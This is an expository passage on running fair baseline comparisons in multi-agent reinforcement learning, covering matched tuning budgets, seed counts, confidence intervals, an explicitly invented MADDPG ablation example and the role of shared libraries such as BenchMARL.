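1. Before training, name the tasks, the library and its release number, the reward weights, the episode length and the type of action. Report every task on the list.
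2. Give each method the same number of configurations and the same number of seeds per configuration. Make the 2017 defaults one of MADDPG's configurations.
3. Match the network sizes, memory and parameter sharing, unless one of these is the invention being tested. Match what agents can find out while acting.
4. Plot the scores against environment steps and also against computing time.
5. Retrain the winning configurations with at least ten fresh seeds. Report an interval for the difference between the methods and the number of failed runs.
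6. Remove the new component, tune what remains with the same budget, and run it with as many seeds.

Matching information is easy to overlook. Gupta and colleagues use a game in which six agents each receive a private random number between 0 and 1, and the team wins only if exactly the two agents with the highest numbers act. If agents cannot communicate and all follow the same rule, the best they can do is act when their number is above 2/3. Exactly two of them then do so with probability

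$$\binom{6}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^4 \approx 0.329$$

The new method won 95.7% of the time and QMIX 23.2%. But the new method's agents receive information computed from everyone's private numbers, and the task is easy for an agent that knows all six. The best baseline, at 45.0%, was DCG, whose agents also exchange messages. An ablation that cut the links between agents lowered the success rate to roughly that of the independent baselines, but it removed both the communication and the method's particular way of using it. Giving QMIX agents all six numbers would separate the effect of having the information from the effect of how the method uses it.

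Gorsane and colleagues follow Papoudakis and colleagues in allowing on-policy methods ten times as many steps as off-policy methods. The two plots in step 4 make such a rule unnecessary, because readers can compare the methods by samples or by hours. In their main table of scores, Li and colleagues trained the baselines for 10 million steps and OMAD for at most 3 million, which is unusually generous to the baselines. This makes their claim that OMAD learns from fewer samples more convincing. However, their ablations cover only simulated robots, so they don't show which part of OMAD helps on particle tasks.

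The number of seeds determines how small a lead the experiment can detect. If the scores of both methods are roughly normal with the same standard deviation, the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero only when the lead is at least this large:

| Runs per method | Lead needed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 0.6 |

When some runs fail completely, the scores are not normally distributed, and a bootstrap interval, computed by resampling the runs many times, is safer. Gorsane and colleagues also recommend summarising results across tasks with the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores. The interquartile mean is less sensitive to outliers, but for MADDPG the outliers may be the main finding. If 5 of 20 runs score 0 and the other 15 score 100, the mean is 75 but the interquartile mean is 100, the same as if no run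 had failed. Step 5 therefore includes reporting the number of failed runs.

### An imagined comparison and its repair

Suppose a team adds an attention layer to MADDPG's critic so that it can weight teammates differently. The team also gives its agents memory and has them share parameters. It tries 60 configurations on three-agent Spread in MPE2, trains the best one for 4 million steps with five seeds, and gets an average return of −24. It then runs MADDPG with its released settings for 1.5 million steps with three seeds and gets −31. The team concludes that attention improves coordination by 23%.

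The experiment supports only the claim about the released code, and only weakly, because it reports no confidence intervals. The two methods differ in tuning, training length, memory, parameter sharing and attention, so any of these differences could explain the 7-point gap.

To repair the comparison, the team changes the baseline one step at a time and runs every version with ten seeds. These numbers are also invented:

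| Version | Mean return | Behind the new method by |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG, released settings | −31.0 | 7.0 |
| Trained for 4 million steps | −29.5 | 5.5 |
| With memory and shared parameters as well | −27.5 | 3.5 |
| With its own search of 60 configurations as well | −25.0 | 1.0 |
| New method | −24.0 | |

The tuned baseline in the fourth row is the new method without attention, so it also serves as the ablation. Attention therefore accounts for at most 1 point of the original 7. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5, the 95% interval for that 1-point difference is about ±1.4, so the benefit could be zero. With 20 seeds, the interval would shrink to about ±0.96 and just exclude zero if the lead were still 1 point.

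The other rows need a more cautious reading because how much of the gap each change closes depends on the order of the changes. For example, longer training may help more once the settings are right. The last row doesn't have this problem, since it compares two methods that differ in one respect.

The repaired paper might still be worth publishing. It could report a small possible gain from attention and a much larger gain from memory, sharing, longer training and tuning. Other users of MADDPG would probably find the larger gain more useful to know about.

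### The case for default settings

There are reasonable arguments for running MADDPG at its defaults. Tuning takes a long time. In the meetup study, where a run took one to three days, testing 30 configurations with one seed each would have taken one to three months on a single machine. Published settings are also easy to reproduce, and they let readers connect results from different papers. Using them also avoids the risk of poor tuning. A team has little incentive to tune a competing method well, and a careless search over the wrong range could leave the baseline worse than at its defaults, while readers are reassured that it was tuned.

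Limited compute is a weak reason for not tuning MADDPG when the same team has searched extensively for its own method's settings. A team that can run only 20 configurations can use 10 for each method. Tuning on Spread takes a modest amount of compute. Based on timings from Papoudakis and colleagues, 30 configurations with three seeds and 2 million steps each need about 22 hours of simulation on one processor thread, plus the time to train the networks.

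Reproducibility doesn't require defaults either, since a team can publish whatever settings it used, and the defaults themselves are ambiguous.

The strongest of these arguments is that half-hearted tuning can weaken the baseline, but the default settings can weaken it just as much on a task unlike the original ones. Including the defaults in the search addresses both problems, because the search should select them, apart from noise, if the other settings are worse. Reporting scores for both the default and tuned settings then keeps the results comparable with older papers and shows how much the tuning mattered.

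Gupta and colleagues largely used the same settings for every method. Sharing settings prevents a team from favouring its own method through extra tuning on each task, but a shared learning rate may still suit one algorithm better than another.

Papers also need to describe tuning specifically. *Test-time Multi-agent Coordination by Decomposed Value Gradient Flow* (2026) reports that its baselines use "their officially reported hyperparameters with comparable tuning budgets". If the settings are the official ones, it is unclear what the tuning budget was used for. Reporting the number of configurations tried for each method would clear this up.

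Running MADDPG with its default settings is most defensible when the task, its version and the networks are close to the original ones, or when the new method also runs with settings chosen in advance on other tasks. In both cases, the paper should name the MADDPG implementation it used and limit its conclusion to that implementation.

### What shared libraries settle

Shared libraries, such as BenchMARL (Bettini and colleagues, 2024), remove some of the accidental differences. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) says BenchMARL lets users run different algorithms on the same environment and compare the results. If a whole comparison runs in one such library, every method gets the same version of the Spread reward, old or new.

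Researchers who use a library still have to choose the tasks and how much tuning to do. A library also doesn't show which part of a method made it win. Maisonhaute and colleagues argue that researchers too often present a complete algorithm without making clear which aspect of the system it changes. Their framework, MARLKIT, therefore splits an experiment into eight interchangeable modules, including the learning method, the reward, communication and the way agents model each other.

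This makes ablations easier to run, but swapping one module is not automatically a fair test, because the remaining settings may suit the module that was removed. If a team tunes the learning rate for a critic with attention and then swaps in a plain critic at the same rate, the plain critic is in the same position as MADDPG in the meetup study. It needs its own hyperparameter search, even if the swap took only one line of code.
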